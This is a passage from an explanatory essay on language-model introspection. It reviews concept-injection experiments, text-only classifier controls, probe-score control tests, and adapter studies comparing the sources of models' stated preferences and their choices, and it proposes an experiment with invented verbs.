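Lindsey's success rate combines detecting an injection with naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Excluding garbled answers, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama reported an injection in 4.3% to 31.7% and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, though Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama 50.

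The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When a model names the right concept, it may be because the injection is still pushing it to talk about that concept.

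They tested this by changing detection and naming separately:

- They made the model say the injected word earlier in the conversation. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by no more than 11.4.
- They stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was in a later layer.
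- They measured when the guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while right ones took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Qwen did not always pass Lederman and Mahowald's controls for detection. At many layers, an injection made it as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. Even at a setting where it was clearly more likely to report one in itself, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported an injection in itself more often than it gave these answers, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the effect is real at some layers. They did not test Claude, whose correct answers might depend more on the injected content.

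A general alarm like this would be of limited use for reporting preferences between sentences. It might go off at "is" in "The keys to the cabinet is", since the wrong verb is also an anomaly, which could help a model reject the sentence. But it wouldn't show how much less probable one acceptable sentence is than another.

Singh and colleagues question whether even detection concerns the model's internal state. In Lindsey's experiment, an injection also makes the trial unusual, so a model could answer correctly by detecting any oddity. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the hidden states unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

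Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result when the only choices were an injected thought or no disturbance, but they also reported injections in gaslight trials. Those reports weren't clearly mistakes, because the models had no option for reporting a strange prompt. When Singh and colleagues added that option to address this, Llama performed near chance, choosing "injected thought" disproportionately often, and Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the three-choice version.

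Lindsey's experiments partly address whether models can distinguish an injected concept from the text they read. While a model read a sentence, he injected an unrelated concept into its activations at those words. Claude models could often repeat the sentence exactly when asked to, and name the concept when asked what they were thinking about, so they had not simply mistaken the injection for text. But a model could do this without being able to tell whether a strange state came from the prompt or from tampering.

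Singh and colleagues point out that failing to identify the source of a disturbance doesn't prove that a model lacks second-order computation. A person might notice feeling anxious without knowing whether the cause was coffee or bad news. Identifying the source wouldn't prove that a model has second-order computation either, since a simple detector might respond to some side effect of injection. Their experiment does show that Lindsey's design cannot distinguish awareness of tampering from a more general sensitivity to anything odd. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which also changed hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, supports a more favourable reading. It found evidence that models process information about the disturbance and regulate whether to report it before they answer. That would be more than a direct reflex, but the evidence concerns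 the same artificial kind of state.

### When the text is enough

Other experiments test whether models can report states that occur naturally. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues projected a model's hidden state for each sentence onto a chosen direction and labelled the sentence by whether the result was high or low. They then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Success looks like introspection, because the labels come from the model's own hidden states.

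Singh and colleagues checked whether the model needed those states. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before any layer has processed them, which carry information about the text but none about the model's later computation. The classifiers were at least as accurate as the model. In a related test, the original labels followed moral judgments about the sentences, and the researchers shuffled the moral labels before deriving the direction. The new direction was just as much a part of the hidden states but no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the text. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

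Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a test of whether models can detect conflicts between their factual knowledge and a prompt. A prompt might contain evidence that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to rate the strength of each belief on a three-level scale. For the belief in the correct answer, Llama 3 70B chose the right level 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers given only the starting representations of "France" and "Rome" reached 50% and 57%. These classifiers had no access to the rest of the prompt, so they could not have measured the conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that they used simple properties, such as how common the names are.

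If a classifier succeeds, a model could do the task without self-access, though it may not have done so. Testing a classifier is still an easy control to run, and it would also suit sentence judgments, because string probability depends partly on features such as word frequency, which a model might use to guess which sentence it would produce. Comparing the model with a very similar model is a stricter control because it also accounts for the knowledge of English they share.

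To remove clues in the text, Aoki and colleagues asked models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave the model a score, calculated from its hidden states by a probe for a property such as positive sentiment. They asked the models to raise the score without telling them what it measured. In one condition, the probe's reading also rose when the researchers rewarded the opposite property or gave random scores. Across four Llama and Qwen models and three sets of sentences, the effects that did depend on the scoring were small and inconsistent. The experiment tested control of internal states rather than reporting of them, so it doesn't contradict Lindsey's results, but it does show that apparent self-access can readily weaken when the text no longer provides clues.

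Models trained to describe hidden states in words may have an advantage with their own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, reports that such models usually work better if they start as copies of the model they describe. Singh and colleagues think this is because a copy already works with the right kind of hidden states, which a different model would have to learn to translate. On this view, the copy has privileged access but no special ability to examine its own processing.

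### Tracing a report and a choice to the same source

Most of these experiments compare what a model reports with what it does. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) examined the model's internals to see whether its reports and its behaviour came from the same computation. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional or invented characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might choose between washing machines that differed in price, noise and three other attributes. The researchers had assigned random weights to these attributes, but in training they showed the model only which option to choose.

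In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and they also inferred the weights from its choices. The correlation between the stated and inferred weights, which they call faithfulness, measures how well the reports describe the model's behaviour. Because the weights were random, the model could not guess them from common sense. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices followed the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but faithfulness was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlation for choices rose to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report its weights.

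The information about preferences seems to have moved to earlier layers in the version that reported them more faithfully. Atkinson and colleagues had trained a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and left the original model unchanged. When they removed the adapter's layers one by one, the more faithful version lost its trained preferences 5 to 6 layers earlier than the less faithful one. In a smaller, 40-layer model, they got much more faithful reports by training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than by training all of them. They suggest that later layers can already put preferences into words, but only if the information reaches them in time.

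To test whether choices and reports shared a source, they trained further adapters, each on the preferences of a single new character. They then turned each adapter up gradually from off to on and estimated how much every part of it contributed to the model's choices. They did the same for its reports. This gave two lists of scores, **a** and **b**, which they compared using cosine similarity:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

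Suppose an adapter's three parts score 3, 1 and 0 for choices. If they score 2, 1 and 0 for reports, the similarity is 0.99, because the same parts matter for both tasks. If they score 0, 1 and 3 for reports, the similarity is 0.10.

The average similarity was 0.34 for 32 adapters with faithful reports and 0.08 for 32 with unfaithful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. In the faithful group, reports and choices both depended most on layer 38. In the unfaithful group, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49.

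These scores only estimate what each part does, so the researchers also switched parts on and off. They ranked the parts by importance for one task, switched on only the most important, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is direct evidence that choices and reports share more causes when the reports are faithful.

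The researchers built all the faithful adapters on the model from step 3,000 and all the unfaithful ones on the model from step 1,000, so some of the difference in similarity could come from longer training rather than faithfulness. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't show whether an individual model's report is faithful. A faithful adapter with a low score might have learned to give the right answer by a separate route.

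How much self-access this shows again depends on the definition. The stored preferences helped cause the reports, which satisfies the permissive definition. An outsider could learn the same weights by watching the model choose, as the researchers did. Their standard procedure used 16 choices to infer the weights and 24 reports to find the stated ones, so the reports were not the more efficient source. The model may also have learned a fact about each character's preferences and repeated it when asked, without monitoring any decision. That would not meet Singh and colleagues' definition.

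### Testing judgments and string probabilities

The same method could show whether a model's judgments and its string probabilities have a common source. Applying it to the sentences about the keys would be difficult, because both tasks require reading English and would use many of the same parts of the model for that reason alone. Atkinson and colleagues largely avoided this problem by confining the new preferences to a small adapter, so an equivalent experiment would need new grammatical preferences.

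Researchers could invent 100 verbs and toss a coin for each to decide whether it takes "to", as in "She blicked to the box" or "She blicked the box". They could then train an adapter on stories that follow these rules but never discuss grammar. Comparing the model's probabilities for the two versions would give ΔDirect, and asking the model in a separate conversation which version is better would give ΔMeta. Since the verbs are new and the rules random, the model could not have learned the answers from a grammar guide.

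If both measures followed the coin tosses, researchers could next score how much each part of the adapter contributes to ΔDirect and to ΔMeta. Very similar scores would suggest a common source. To test this, they could switch on only the parts that matter most for string probability and see whether the judgments changed too. They could compare the results with those from adapters saved earlier in training, whose probabilities followed the rules but whose judgments did not.

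A common source would not show that the model had used its probabilities to answer, since both measures might depend on what it had learned about each verb. The researchers could test between these explanations by changing a word's probability without changing the grammar. In a further set of stories, for example, characters might always sit on a "sofa" and never on a "couch". If the adapter parts that made "sofa" more probable also made the model answer that it was more likely to produce a sentence with that word, the answer could not come from a signal of grammaticality.

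This design would also make it easier to compare a model with its near-twin. Two copies trained on opposite coin tosses would prefer opposite sentences, so a same-model effect could be large, rather than the 0.003 expected for ordinary seed variants. But that effect alone would not establish self-access, because training on the stories could change each copy's probabilities and its answers through separate mechanisms. The scores for the adapter's parts would help show whether this had happened.
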